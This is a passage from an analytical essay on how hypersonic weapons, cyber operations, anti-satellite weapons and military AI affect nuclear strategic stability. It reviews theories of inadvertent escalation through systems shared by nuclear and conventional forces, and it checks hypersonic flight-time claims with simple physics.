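# Hypersonic weapons, cyber operations, space weapons and artificial intelligence: their combined effects on strategic stability

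## Strategic stability and the systems that nuclear and conventional forces share

Strategic stability exists when nuclear-armed states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up their nuclear forces (arms-race stability). American analysts developed the idea in the 1950s, when they worried mainly about a surprise attack on bombers and missiles still on the ground. Four newer technologies now complicate it: hypersonic weapons, cyber operations, anti-satellite weapons and military artificial intelligence. A state can use any of them without setting off a nuclear explosion, but they can still affect the risk of nuclear war. The United States, and probably Russia and China, run conventional and nuclear missions through many of the same satellites, radars and networks, so an attack meant to disrupt one kind of mission can also disrupt the other.

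### Why a secure second strike is supposed to keep the peace

Strategic stability also has wider definitions. In a chapter for Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace attributes a list of three definitions to Edward Warner, an American negotiator of New START. That treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each until 5 February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The list begins with the narrow sense, followed by the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and then a world of peaceful and harmonious relations. American officials mostly use the narrow sense. Russian officials often include the balance of conventional forces, and much Chinese writing doubts that the concept fits a relationship as unequal as the one between China and the United States. The PIR Center's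 *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) adopts the narrow sense as its baseline and finds it close to a joint statement by the Soviet Union and the United States on future arms talks. The narrow sense is practical because, unlike "harmonious relations", it lets analysts test whether a particular weapon gives anyone a reason to shoot first.

The theory behind it comes largely from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that in a crisis the fear of an attack could itself cause one. Suppose a government puts the chance that its opponent is about to launch at p. If it waits and the attack comes, it suffers damage A. If it strikes first, it suffers only R, the damage that the opponent's surviving weapons can still do. Striking first looks better when R is less than p × A, that is, when p is greater than R/A. If a first strike would cut R to a tenth of A, striking first looks better once p exceeds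 10 per cent. If nearly all of the opponent's weapons would survive, R is almost as large as A, and the government would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking first made sense. The calculation is greatly simplified, since no government can put figures on A or p, but it shows how a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, makes pre-emption less attractive. Fear of an attack also reinforces itself, because when one side's threshold for striking first is low, the other side's estimate of p goes up.

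Oddly, each side should therefore want its opponent's weapons to be safe from attack. Schelling recalls in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume that senators once asked Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, why he was pleased that the Soviet Union was making its forces invulnerable. McNamara answered that the Soviets could not think of attacking unless they believed themselves open to a pre-emptive attack. The same reasoning led the United States to keep some bombers always in the air, to give up missiles that took longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and to put others in hardened silos and submarines. It also counted against missile defences, which could intercept a weakened retaliation and so make R smaller. Arms-race stability concerns the same problem over a longer period. A government that doubts its forces would survive has a reason to build more, and the new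 weapons then give its opponent a reason to do the same.

There are two objections to this picture. The first concerns the goal. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that in 1961 Schelling was advising President Kennedy to plan for "a war of nerve" over Berlin, in which nuclear weapons would be used to raise the risk deliberately. The United States had promised to defend allies against a stronger conventional army, and mutual vulnerability made that promise harder to believe. The second objection, from Acton, is a stronger reason not to be complacent about crises. Cold War analysts mostly worried about a massive strike meant to disarm the opponent. Acton argues that a frightened state would more likely fire a few nuclear weapons to scare the other side into backing down. A crisis could therefore be unstable even if most of a country's missiles would survive an attack.

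Surviving missiles are also of little use without orders. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, observes that much of the literature treats a secure second strike as easy to get, and that weak points in command systems undermine this assumption. Cutting the communications lowers R in the sum above, just as destroying the missiles does. A state can guard against this by letting lower-level commanders fire on their own, but that raises the risk of a launch the leadership did not want. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because the weapons should always fire when the leadership orders it and never otherwise.

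### Four technologies

Hypersonic weapons travel at more than five times the speed of sound. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) notes that intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) do too. The newer weapons fly lower than ICBMs and can manoeuvre, though how much this helps them against sensors and defences has to be calculated. A hypersonic glide vehicle separates from a booster rocket and glides unpowered through the upper atmosphere, while a hypersonic cruise missile is powered by an air-breathing engine called a scramjet. These weapons appeal to planners because they offer a chance to hit radars, missile batteries and command posts early in a war. By early 2023 Russia had put its nuclear-armed Avangard glider on some of its ICBMs, China had tested the DF-17, a medium-range missile whose glider can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and the United States was developing hypersonic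 weapons for conventional use only. Several other countries also had programmes.

Cyber operations use access to an opponent's computers to steal or corrupt information or to disable the machines. Arie's *New Domains and Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes the cases related to nuclear matters. In the 1990s investigators found that outsiders could have taken over a US Navy transmitter in Maine that sent orders to missile submarines. The Stuxnet malware, which became public in 2010, wrecked more than 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. It probably got in on a USB stick, so disconnecting a system from the internet does not guarantee its safety. In December 2020 it emerged that intruders had entered the network of the agency that looks after American warheads. Arie knows of no case in which anyone broke into a nuclear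 weapons system itself. Cyber capabilities are probably the easiest of the four technologies to acquire, since the tools cost far less than a missile programme.

An anti-satellite weapon is any means of destroying or disabling a satellite. The crude version is a missile fired from the ground. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites this way, but none has fired a missile at another country's. A state can also use one satellite to attack another, dazzle a satellite's sensors with a laser, hack its ground station, or jam its radio link. According to Arie, jamming is cheap, and the victim may not be able to tell it from ordinary interference. Many more states can therefore use it than the four that have tested missiles, and a government in a crisis may not know whether it has been attacked.

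Military artificial intelligence is software that does jobs such as recognising targets, steering vehicles, sorting intelligence and suggesting courses of action. It mostly acts through other systems. Klare describes two main uses. The first is in weapons that can find and attack targets without a human operator, which all the major powers are developing and in some cases fielding. The second is in programs that help commanders handle large amounts of battlefield data. The first use matters to nuclear planners because, for example, an underwater drone that can follow an attack submarine can also follow one that carries nuclear missiles. Arie predicts that AI will also help attackers in cyberspace, to the point where tracing an attack in the time available for a nuclear decision becomes nearly impossible. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, intends to use AI to speed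 up human decisions while keeping a human "in the loop", as its then commander put it.

### From a launch to an order

A nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system consists of the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites one estimate that the system has about 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space.

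The sequence begins with infrared satellites in high orbits, which detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of lift-off, while its engines are still burning. These satellites serve conventional war as much as nuclear war. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 manual that Strategic Command released in redacted form and may since have replaced. The manual describes one set of satellites feeding two chains of warning. The strategic chain informs the president and must be as close to error-free as its operators can make it. The theatre chain warns regional commanders of incoming shorter-range missiles, and it deliberately accepts more false alarms in return for speed because troops have little time to take cover.

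The United States does not want to base a nuclear decision on one kind of sensor, so its procedure calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, normally infrared and radar. The radars track the missile after its engines have cut out. They are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, and all of them also help keep track of satellites. At the sites in California, Greenland and Britain, the manual gives equal priority to warning of an attack and supplying tracks to missile defences. How far this makes them conventional assets depends on geography. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, judged that only the British radar, at Fylingdales, was likely to play a significant part in defending against non-nuclear ballistic missiles, but that longer-range conventional missiles would bring other radars into that role.

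Officers then have to determine whether the sensors have detected a real launch or only sunlight, aurora or a known satellite. They work out whether a launch threatens North America and pass the result up the chain of command. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, gives the formal assessment. Nuclear and conventional roles also overlap here, because the missile warning centre that supports this assessment also checks reports of regional launches for commanders overseas. According to the manual, the centre's staff can adjust the rate of false reports but can never reduce it to zero.

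The decision is the only purely nuclear step. The president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, who describe the attack and the options. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power that the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces to a 1948 policy document. According to Arceneaux, Russian procedure requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together. An ICBM can travel between continents in under thirty minutes, and detecting the attack, assessing it and launching a response take up part of that time. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. This limit applies only if the president wants to fire before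 the incoming warheads land, a practice known as launch on warning. A president confident that enough forces and communications would survive could wait.

If the president orders a nuclear strike, command posts send the order as a coded message to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list the channels: telephone lines, undersea cables, satellites and special aircraft, some of which rely on commercial infrastructure. The hardened communications satellites (the AEHF constellation) carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces. The aircraft are mainly for the worst emergencies. Acton considers airborne relays currently the least vulnerable link, though long-range hypersonic interceptors could one day threaten them.

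So every step except the decision shares equipment or staff with conventional operations, partly to save money. Acton writes that since the Cold War the American system has come to depend more on shared assets while cost-cutting has removed spares, so each shared satellite matters more than it used to. Nobody outside the Russian and Chinese governments knows whether their systems have lost spare capacity in the same way.

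### Three forms of entanglement

Entanglement means links between nuclear and non-nuclear forces through which an attack on one affects, or seems to affect, the other. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) brought together American, Russian and Chinese authors, and its cases fall into three categories that are easy to confuse.

The first is shared systems, such as the satellites and radars just described. Some Chinese experts have argued that in a conventional war China should consider destroying American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get through to regional targets. Washington could see the same act as an attempt to stop it from detecting Chinese ICBMs. Knowing the attacker's true purpose would help, but the damage to American nuclear warning would remain.

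Dual-capable weapons raise a different problem because an opponent may misidentify their warheads. China's DF-26, a ground-launched ballistic missile, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Brown's *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* reports an interview in which Acton describes two hypothetical American intelligence errors involving the missile. If China deploys DF-26s with conventional warheads and the United States thinks they are nuclear, Washington will see a nuclear escalation that has not happened. If the warheads are nuclear and the United States thinks they are conventional, US forces may hunt down the missiles, and China would then lose nuclear weapons to an opponent that thought it was fighting a conventional war.

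The third form is the placement of nuclear and conventional forces close together. Russia keeps its missile submarines and strategic bombers at the same bases as its conventional warships and aircraft, so a raid on the conventional forces could also destroy nuclear ones. In Acton and colleagues, the Russian contributors attribute this to cost and administrative convenience, and reject the idea that Moscow arranged it to shield its conventional forces behind a nuclear threat. The Chinese contributors give much the same explanation for how China's forces came to be mixed, but add that China is now discovering that the mixing may protect its conventional forces, and is therefore reluctant to separate them.

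All four technologies can affect these links, and each can change the effects of the others. Early-warning satellites are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of a long-range glide weapon. Acton argues that if the United States deploys such weapons with conventional warheads, Russian early-warning satellites that may have had no role in conventional war will gain one, and American planners will have a reason to attack them. Analysts who studied glide weapons and anti-satellite weapons separately would miss this interaction.

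Yet most work deals with one technology at a time. Klare gives autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyber attack and automated command a chapter each. Acton suggests separate agreements between governments, including treaty limits on long-range gliders, a ceiling on the altitude of anti-satellite tests and a norm against cyber interference with command systems. This leaves open how the four technologies affect strategic stability in combination, and why researchers and negotiators mostly handle them one by one.

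## Theories of how a non-nuclear attack could lead to nuclear war

In the 1980s the US Navy planned to open a war with the Soviet Union by sending attack submarines north to hunt the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The political scientist Barry Posen thought this needlessly dangerous. NATO's strategy was to prolong the conventional phase of a war, and sinking missile submarines would reduce the force that Moscow relied on for retaliation. In Filipoff's *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, Posen recalls worrying that the Soviet leadership would see the start of a counterforce attack (an attack on its nuclear forces) and might use nuclear weapons to warn the Americans off.

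Posen first made the argument in an article, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), and expanded it in a book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect its opponent to find the action escalatory. It differs from an accident, such as a computer fault, and from a decision to start a nuclear war. Posen draws on three bodies of theory to explain how it could happen. He takes the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, from international relations theory. He uses organisation theory to help explain why armed forces like offensive plans and dislike civilians interfering with them. For example, he thought the navy was too invested in its submarine offensive to hold back. He takes the fog of war, in which commanders act on late or wrong information, from strategic theory.

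In *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, a paper for a study supporting US Strategic Command, Bahney and Péczeli (2021) break the process into steps. In a crisis, each military watches closely for signs of an attack on its nuclear forces. Then a conventional operation with purely regional aims damages something nuclear. The planners may not have foreseen this, and the civilians above them may not understand it. The side that was hit reacts harshly, and its opponent, unaware of having provoked anything, takes the reaction for new hostility. Because a war is already under way, the spiral can be much more extreme than in peacetime. Every step is plausible without anyone being mad or incompetent. But the list doesn't cover why a frightened government would order a nuclear strike, which is the hardest step to explain.

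### An illustration: blinding the warning satellites

The following scenario is invented, but it builds on a hypothetical that James Acton gave in Brown's interview. Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war over the Baltic states. Russia is firing conventional missiles at the ports and airfields where NATO reinforcements arrive. American infrared satellites detect each launch, which gives missile defences in Europe time to prepare. Russia disables several of these satellites so that its conventional missiles can get through. It has no plan to use nuclear weapons, but the United States relies on the same satellites to warn it of a nuclear attack.

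The scenario also works in reverse, with the United States disabling Russian warning satellites so that its own conventional missiles get through. NATO has few troops near the Baltic states and depends on rapid reinforcement, so Acton expects that the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to buy time. Acton calls the operation in both versions an "incidental attack", meaning a non-nuclear attack on shared systems that is meant to weaken the opponent's conventional operations but also weakens its nuclear command system.

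Bahney and Péczeli expect each side to consider cyber or anti-satellite operations early in a crisis, especially ones that are reversible or limited to a region. Such operations kill nobody directly, the public may never hear of them, and the victim may take a while to work out who was responsible. Once fighting starts, each side may consider physically destroying the systems that these operations target.

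### Acton's three routes to escalation

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) describes three mechanisms that could turn an incidental attack into a nuclear crisis. One of them, crisis instability, is an old concept. Acton identified the other two, "misinterpreted warning" and the "damage-limitation window", which mostly concern American reactions. The policy paper *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao 2018) explains all three step by step.

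**Crisis instability** starts with an American attack on Russia or China. Both governments already worry that the United States could destroy much of their nuclear force, perhaps without using nuclear weapons, and that missile defences could intercept what was left. A conventional war could deepen these fears if the United States hit radars or communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, or bombed nuclear weapons by mistake. Hunting submarines could have the same effect, because the opponent might be unable to tell whether the targets were attack submarines or missile submarines. The victim of a cyber operation could also mistake software that only collects intelligence for software meant to disable the system.

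In each case the target concludes that its ability to retaliate is in danger, and its likely first response is to protect that ability. Russia could disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or issue nuclear threats, and Washington might mistake any of these for preparations to strike first. In the reversed satellite scenario, Acton, Li and Zhao suggest that Moscow might begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles, so that it could fire at very short notice if it also lost its ground radars or they detected an incoming attack. Officers would then have much less time to catch a mistaken radar reading. In extreme circumstances Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping.

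China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and almost all Chinese analysts trust the pledge. Even if China kept it, American officials could misread the dispersal of Chinese missiles. Acton adds that the danger would grow if China adopted launch on warning, because it would then depend much more on its sensors.

In **misinterpreted warning**, by contrast, Russia or China attacks American sensors or communications to help its conventional forces, and Washington wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is coming. This can happen even if the United States is confident that its own weapons would survive. In the original satellite scenario, American officials know that an enemy planning a limited nuclear strike would also want to blind the satellites, which help defend the American homeland. Losing the satellites would remove one of the two independent kinds of sensor that American procedure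 calls for, so officials would have less information than usual when judging why the enemy attacked them.

Acton, Li and Zhao think Washington would probably try to protect its remaining systems, perhaps by bombing Russian anti-satellite weapons, rather than reply at once with nuclear weapons. If the anti-satellite weapons were deeper inside Russia than anything NATO had struck before, the raids could start the crisis-instability process in Moscow. Washington might also threaten nuclear use, a threat that is hard to drop once an attack has happened. It made such a threat in its 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review*, in response to the possibility of attacks on nuclear command systems.

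**The damage-limitation window** is the least intuitive of the three. If a war turns nuclear, American planners intend to destroy as many of the opponent's nuclear weapons as they can before it fires them, and to intercept some of the rest. Finding mobile missiles takes very good sensors and communications. If Russia has blinded some satellites and looks ready to attack more systems, American leaders may fear that they will be unable to limit the damage if the war later turns nuclear, even if they don't believe a nuclear attack is imminent.

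Some invented figures show when this fear would matter. Suppose that a full Russian attack would do damage A, and that an American strike on Russia's nuclear forces would reduce this to 0.7A. If the United States could achieve the same reduction later, it should wait, since the war may never turn nuclear. Now suppose that the United States could reduce the damage only to 0.95A after losing its sensors. Let q be the chance that the war turns nuclear even if the United States waits. The expected damage is 0.7A if it strikes now and q × 0.95A if it waits, so striking looks better once q exceeds 0.7/0.95, or about 74 per cent. If leaders believed that a strike now would cut the damage to 0.3A, the threshold would fall to about 32 per cent.

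Much depends on what leaders believe about their own forces. In a preface added after publication, Acton denies having suggested that the United States could disarm Russia or China. Damage limitation would almost certainly fail, but political leaders might not know this, or might be reluctant to give up the option in a large war. Of the three routes, this one seems the least likely to lead directly to a nuclear strike, because leaders would have to be both pessimistic about the war and wrongly confident in the plan. It could more easily lead to conventional attacks on Russian nuclear forces, which would again give Moscow reason to fear for its deterrent.

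### Skipped steps and mental shortcuts

Acton's routes all begin with a conventional war between major powers. Rebecca Hersman argues in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) that a strategic crisis might arise without such a war. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. Hersman instead describes a "wormhole" through which states could move suddenly and unintentionally between low-level conflict and a strategic crisis.

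Hersman argues that warning systems used to have a firebreak, a boundary between kinds of conflict that opponents recognise and hesitate to cross. When a warning system served only nuclear missions, attacking it did nothing for a conventional campaign and was an unmistakable sign that a nuclear attack was coming. Sharing the system between missions gives an attacker a conventional reason to hit it and makes the attack harder to interpret. Conventional systems can also take on nuclear roles. If hypersonic missiles evade traditional radars and satellites, the United States may need conventional surveillance systems for nuclear warning, and an opponent might attack those systems without knowing that they had a nuclear role.

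Hersman's other two paths depend less on shared hardware. In one, an opponent could spread disinformation through faked video and social media to make the public and officials doubt the people running a nuclear command system, without breaking into the system itself. In the other, smaller nuclear powers may take greater risks because they expect a larger state to step in, or may feel pressed to strike first because their few weapons are vulnerable. In the satellite scenario, Russia would go directly from a regional missile campaign to attacking the system that warns Washington of nuclear war. A fake announcement of a nuclear alert would be harder to disprove while the satellites were down.

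Hersman's wormhole metaphor describes how a crisis could skip steps, but it doesn't explain why a leader would then use nuclear weapons. That explanation usually has to come from Acton's mechanisms. Hersman's own example of disinformation also suggests that it could calm a crisis as well as worsen it. During the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, false stories spread quickly and the two governments disagreed about whether India had shot down a Pakistani F-16. Yet Hersman suggests that these incompatible accounts may have let both governments claim success and back down. Hersman considers that a shaky basis for stability, which seems fair.

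*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026), which introduces a collection of essays in the *Texas National Security Review*, focuses on the people making the decisions. Classical deterrence theory treated leaders' mistakes as small and random, but behavioural research has found that they are large and systematic. People who are surprised or short of time rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace slower analysis. Many of the new technologies leave leaders with less time and more information to absorb, the conditions in which they are most likely to use these shortcuts.

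Overconfidence causes harm earlier, when leaders overestimate their weapons or their ability to predict an opponent's response. Trinkunas and Lin, drawing on an essay by Michael Horowitz, describe trust in a new technology as swinging between unreasonable scepticism and unreasonable faith. When they have too much faith, officials may accept a computer's assessment because they assume machines are less biased than people.

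In the satellite scenario, overconfidence could lead Russian planners to assume that Washington would recognise a limited, conventional operation. American officials, under time pressure, might then settle on the most vivid explanation for the loss of the satellites. Overconfidence and time pressure make misinterpreted warning more likely, and perhaps the damage-limitation window too, without requiring a separate chain of events. Much of the time pressure comes from policy, however. Trinkunas and Lin trace it largely to land-based missiles in fixed sites, which an enemy could destroy on the ground. If the United States relied on submarines and aircraft instead, it would have less reason to launch on warning.

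### Would anyone actually use the weapons?

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, think that these theories go wrong at the final step. They argue that nearly all the theories depend on "use it or lose it", in which a state fires its nuclear weapons because it fears losing them. They call this a false dilemma because a threatened state could instead negotiate, surrender, retaliate conventionally, send its submarines to sea, disperse its missiles or make nuclear threats. Firing first at the United States, which has a secure second strike, would invite the attack that the state feared.

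Schelling's comparison between striking first and waiting supports the same conclusion, and the objection seems right as a criticism of a large pre-emptive strike. Some writers on entanglement use the phrase "use it or lose it" as if it needed no explanation.

Kroenig and Massa's objection works less well against the rest of the argument. Several of the safer options they list, such as dispersing missiles, alerting bombers and making nuclear threats, are steps that Acton, Li and Zhao expect an opponent to misread, which could worsen the crisis. Escalation through misinterpreted warning also doesn't depend on a state's fear of losing its weapons. Kroenig and Massa accept that a state with a survivable force, such as Russia, can make credible threats of limited nuclear war, so their objection doesn't rule out the limited Russian strike in Acton's account. They also call it plausible that alerts,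 or giving lower commanders authority to launch, could raise the risk of a nuclear accident.

Kroenig and Massa also make a practical objection. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres per hour, detected 100 kilometres away, arrives in six minutes. In that time a government would have to identify it, inform its leaders, decide, send the order and launch. They doubt that any state could do this, and no nuclear power has a plan for automatic launch in such a case. This is a good argument against the idea that a single aircraft with an unknown payload could trigger a nuclear strike. It has little force in the satellite scenario, where a state could be blinded for days and its leaders would have time to grow more afraid.

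Bahney and Péczeli, writing a few months later, cite Kroenig and Massa and agree that the major powers have used dual-capable weapons for decades without nuclear escalation. But they see the main danger in shared command and warning systems, which cyber and anti-satellite weapons now threaten. This distinction seems right because, although Kroenig and Massa discuss attacks on command systems, most of their evidence concerns aircraft and missiles.

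The historical cases that Kroenig and Massa cite do not closely match the scenarios in these theories. Soviet fighters fought nuclear-capable American bombers in the Korean War, and India used its nuclear-capable Mirage 2000 aircraft against Pakistan in the 1999 Kargil conflict and in later clashes. None of this led to nuclear use, but Kroenig and Massa found no case in which dual-use weapons could plausibly have disarmed a nuclear opponent. Their example of an attack on command systems is the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition wrecked Iraq's command network and Saddam Hussein still did not use chemical weapons. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its opponents did. Kroenig and Massa call the case an imperfect analogue and acknowledge that there is no comparable case of a blinding attack on a nuclear-armed state's command system.

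Even a better set of cases would provide limited evidence about the risk of escalation. Suppose that one in twenty conventional attacks on a nuclear power's warning or command systems led to nuclear use, which would be an alarming rate. Ten such attacks would still have a 60 per cent chance of passing without nuclear use (0.95^10), and it would take 59 to bring that chance below 5 per cent. This calculation assumes that cases are independent and equally risky, which is not true of real wars, but it shows that a series of attacks can pass without nuclear use even when the danger is serious. Kroenig and Massa therefore go well beyond their evidence when they advise that the United States can continue targeting shared systems with little fear of inadvertent escalation.

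Some skeptics of these theories reject explanations based on panic or bad judgement, arguing that a leader who makes irrational decisions might launch for all sorts of reasons, "including because it is Tuesday." Trinkunas and Lin counter that if errors are systematic, they should be more common when leaders are surprised and have little time, as they would be after a blinding attack. This reply would be stronger with direct evidence about nuclear decisions, because research on how people choose under pressure doesn't show whether a president would become more aggressive or freeze.

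### Politics, substitution and fear

Talmadge (2019), in *Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks*, examined three Cold War cases and found little support for treating new technology as an independent, primary driver of escalation that would otherwise not have happened. Technology was more often an intervening variable, linking a state's political aims and strategy to escalation. Posen's submarine example fits this view well. The danger came from the navy's decision to send its submarines after Soviet missile submarines. Posen would have kept the same submarines and torpedoes behind defensive barriers further south.

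Acton's position is closer to Talmadge's than the word "entanglement" suggests. Acton calls the growing emphasis on attacking command systems in conventional war plans a critical driver of the risk, and says a larger NATO force near the Baltic states would reduce the need for strikes deep in Russia. Technology can still matter a lot as an intervening variable, since Russia can't blind a satellite without an anti-satellite weapon, however strong its reasons. If Talmadge is right, the number of weapons each side has will be a poor predictor of escalation, and analysts should look first at what each side wants from the war and how it plans to fight.

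Trinkunas and Lin are pessimistic, but they also present the more optimistic argument that the new weapons replace nuclear ones. Accurate long-range conventional weapons can do some things that once required a nuclear warhead, so a leader under pressure has another option. Better surveillance can give leaders more time, and good cyber defence can stop attackers from blocking orders. They also point to the war in Ukraine, where both sides had used a range of new technologies by early 2026 without nuclear escalation.

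The war in Ukraine supports the claim that advanced conventional weapons can be useful below the nuclear threshold. It is weaker evidence about war between nuclear powers, since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and NATO has not fought Russia directly. Ukraine's strikes on Russian warning radars and bombers come closer to the conditions that Acton describes. But a conventional weapon accurate enough to replace a nuclear one can also threaten the opponent's nuclear forces. Trinkunas and Lin note that an attacker might expect less risk of nuclear retaliation if it used only conventional weapons against those forces. Replacing nuclear weapons with conventional ones could therefore make the attacker less likely to use nuclear weapons but the victim more likely to do so.

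The last objection is that entanglement may keep the peace because leaders fear it. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of several books that doubt whether nuclear weapons have calmed international politics, argues that fear of inadvertent escalation can restrain states that are vulnerable to each other. Kroenig and Massa similarly argue that leaders who believe the theory may avoid attacking shared systems. They add that mixing forces makes a disarming strike harder by giving the attacker more targets to destroy, and that a state losing its forces may sue for peace.

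The risk of nuclear war by this path is the chance that someone attacks a shared system multiplied by the chance that the attack leads to nuclear use. Entanglement could lower the first and raise the second. If it halved the chance of an attack but made escalation after an attack three times as likely, the total risk would rise by half. Nobody has reliable figures for either chance, so the deterrence argument doesn't refute Acton's, but it does mean that more entanglement need not always increase the risk.

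Deterrence of this kind also depends on leaders recognizing the danger in their own plans as well as their opponents'. Acton, Li and Zhao found that few people in Russia or China regarded inadvertent escalation as a serious risk, and saw little sign that American war planning fully accounted for it. Bahney and Péczeli write that the major powers want rivals to believe that attacking mixed forces is very dangerous, but also want the freedom to treat it as less dangerous when they attack.

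### Observations that would separate the theories

Nuclear weapons have been used too rarely to test these theories, and the absence of nuclear use proves little about them. The theories differ on what officials would believe and do after an attack on a system that supports both nuclear and conventional forces, so evidence of those beliefs and actions is a better test.

| Theory | Would count in its favour | Would count against it |
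|---|---|---|
| Crisis instability | The victim disperses or readies nuclear weapons, and records show that it feared for their survival | The victim leaves its nuclear forces as they were because it trusts them to survive |
| Misinterpreted warning | Officials raise their estimate of an imminent nuclear attack after losing sensors | Officials correctly recognise a conventional operation and keep their estimate unchanged |
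| Damage-limitation window | Leaders consider striking nuclear forces earlier because they expect to lose the sensors they need | Leaders expect to lose the sensors and do not bring such strikes forward |
| Wormhole escalation | A crisis moves from disinformation or cyber operations to nuclear alerts without major conventional fighting | Comparable crises stay limited or escalate in recognisable stages |
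| Time pressure and mental shortcuts | Experienced officials with the same evidence escalate more when they have less time | Less time makes no difference or makes them more cautious |

Satellites can detect missiles leaving their garrisons, but a government's beliefs are harder to observe. A dispersal alone doesn't show whether the government feared a disarming strike or wanted to send a signal. Posen knows of no thorough search of the Soviet archives that would show how Moscow understood the American submarine plan, even though the Soviet Union no longer exists.

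## Hypersonic weapons in flight calculations and in combat

Several theories of escalation depend on leaders having little time and not knowing what an incoming weapon is aimed at. Hypersonic weapons are said to make both problems worse. In 2019 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to reach the United States and that a hypersonic weapon could take half as long, or less. Outsiders can check such claims without secret designs, because flight time follows from physics. The war in Ukraine has added some evidence from combat.

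### How a glide vehicle flies

*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) divides the flight of a glide weapon into six phases. A rocket accelerates the vehicle and drops away. The vehicle coasts above the atmosphere, re-enters it and pulls out of its dive. It then glides nearly level, usually some tens of kilometres up, and finally dives at its target. The first two phases are much the same as for a ballistic missile, and the rocket can be identical. A glider can turn, but a ballistic warhead stays on its arc through space, so a defender who has tracked the warhead briefly can work out where it will land. A hypersonic cruise missile can also turn, and its engine keeps its speed up, but it is unlikely to match the speed or range of the best gliders.

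A glider stays up by generating lift, which always comes with drag. Engineers describe the trade-off with the lift-to-drag ratio, L/D. Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, estimated a ratio of 2.6 for the HTV-2, an experimental American glider, from data on its test flights. That ratio largely determines how fast a glider slows down. In level flight, lift has to support whatever part of the glider's weight its motion around the curved Earth does not already offset. The rate at which it loses speed is therefore roughly

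a = (g − v²/r) / (L/D)

where g is gravity (about 9.7 m/s² at that height), v is the speed and r is the distance from the Earth's centre. At 6 km/s, the v²/r term cancels more than half of gravity, and the glider loses about 1.6 metres per second every second. At 3 km/s the term cancels only a seventh of gravity and the loss doubles to 3.2. Adding this up along the path, the glider's speed falls from 6 to 3 km/s over about 5,900 km. Tracy and Wright's much more detailed computer model gives 6,000 km.

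### Faster than a ballistic missile?

Tracy and Wright modelled a 1,000-kilogram glider based on the HTV-2 and a ballistic warhead of the same mass. They simulated launching both on a Minotaur IV, a rocket adapted from an American intercontinental missile, so that any difference in arrival time would come from the path. Ten minutes into the flight, after re-entering and pulling up, the glider was 3,100 km from its launch point and had slowed from 7.1 to 6.1 km/s.

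In the model, a glider takes 25 minutes to fly from western Russia to the eastern United States. A ballistic warhead on the most fuel-efficient path, which climbs more than 1,000 km above the Earth, takes slightly longer. A ballistic warhead on a depressed trajectory, in which the rocket turns sharply and keeps the warhead low, arrives before the glider, and its lead grows with distance. The figure given to the senators compared a ballistic missile fired from Russia with a hypersonic weapon fired from much closer. A ballistic missile fired from a submarine near the American coast would have the same advantage of a shorter distance.

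Defenders of the American programmes raised two objections. Defense News' *In support of US hypersonic system development* (2021) pointed out that the model covers only long-range weapons, which were just some of those the Pentagon was developing. Breaking Defense (2021) questioned whether the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, is a good guide to newer gliders. Tracy and Wright call the HTV-2's lift-to-drag ratio relatively low, and say that a higher one would improve speed and range if the materials could stand the heat.

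However, a better glider would not change the result much over intercontinental distances. By the simple formula above, a 5,000-kilometre glide that starts at 6.1 km/s takes 16 minutes. With no drag it would take just under 14, so even a perfect glider would save only two or three minutes, far less than half the flight time. The objection about range is stronger. The intercontinental results do not carry over to the shorter-range American weapons, which are cone-shaped rather than wedge-shaped, and less information about them is public.

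Tracy and Wright also argue that defence officials spread misleading comparisons because they needed Congress to fund the weapons. The comparisons were misleading, but the evidence for that motive is weaker than the flight calculation.

### Radars, satellites and the loss of a second opinion

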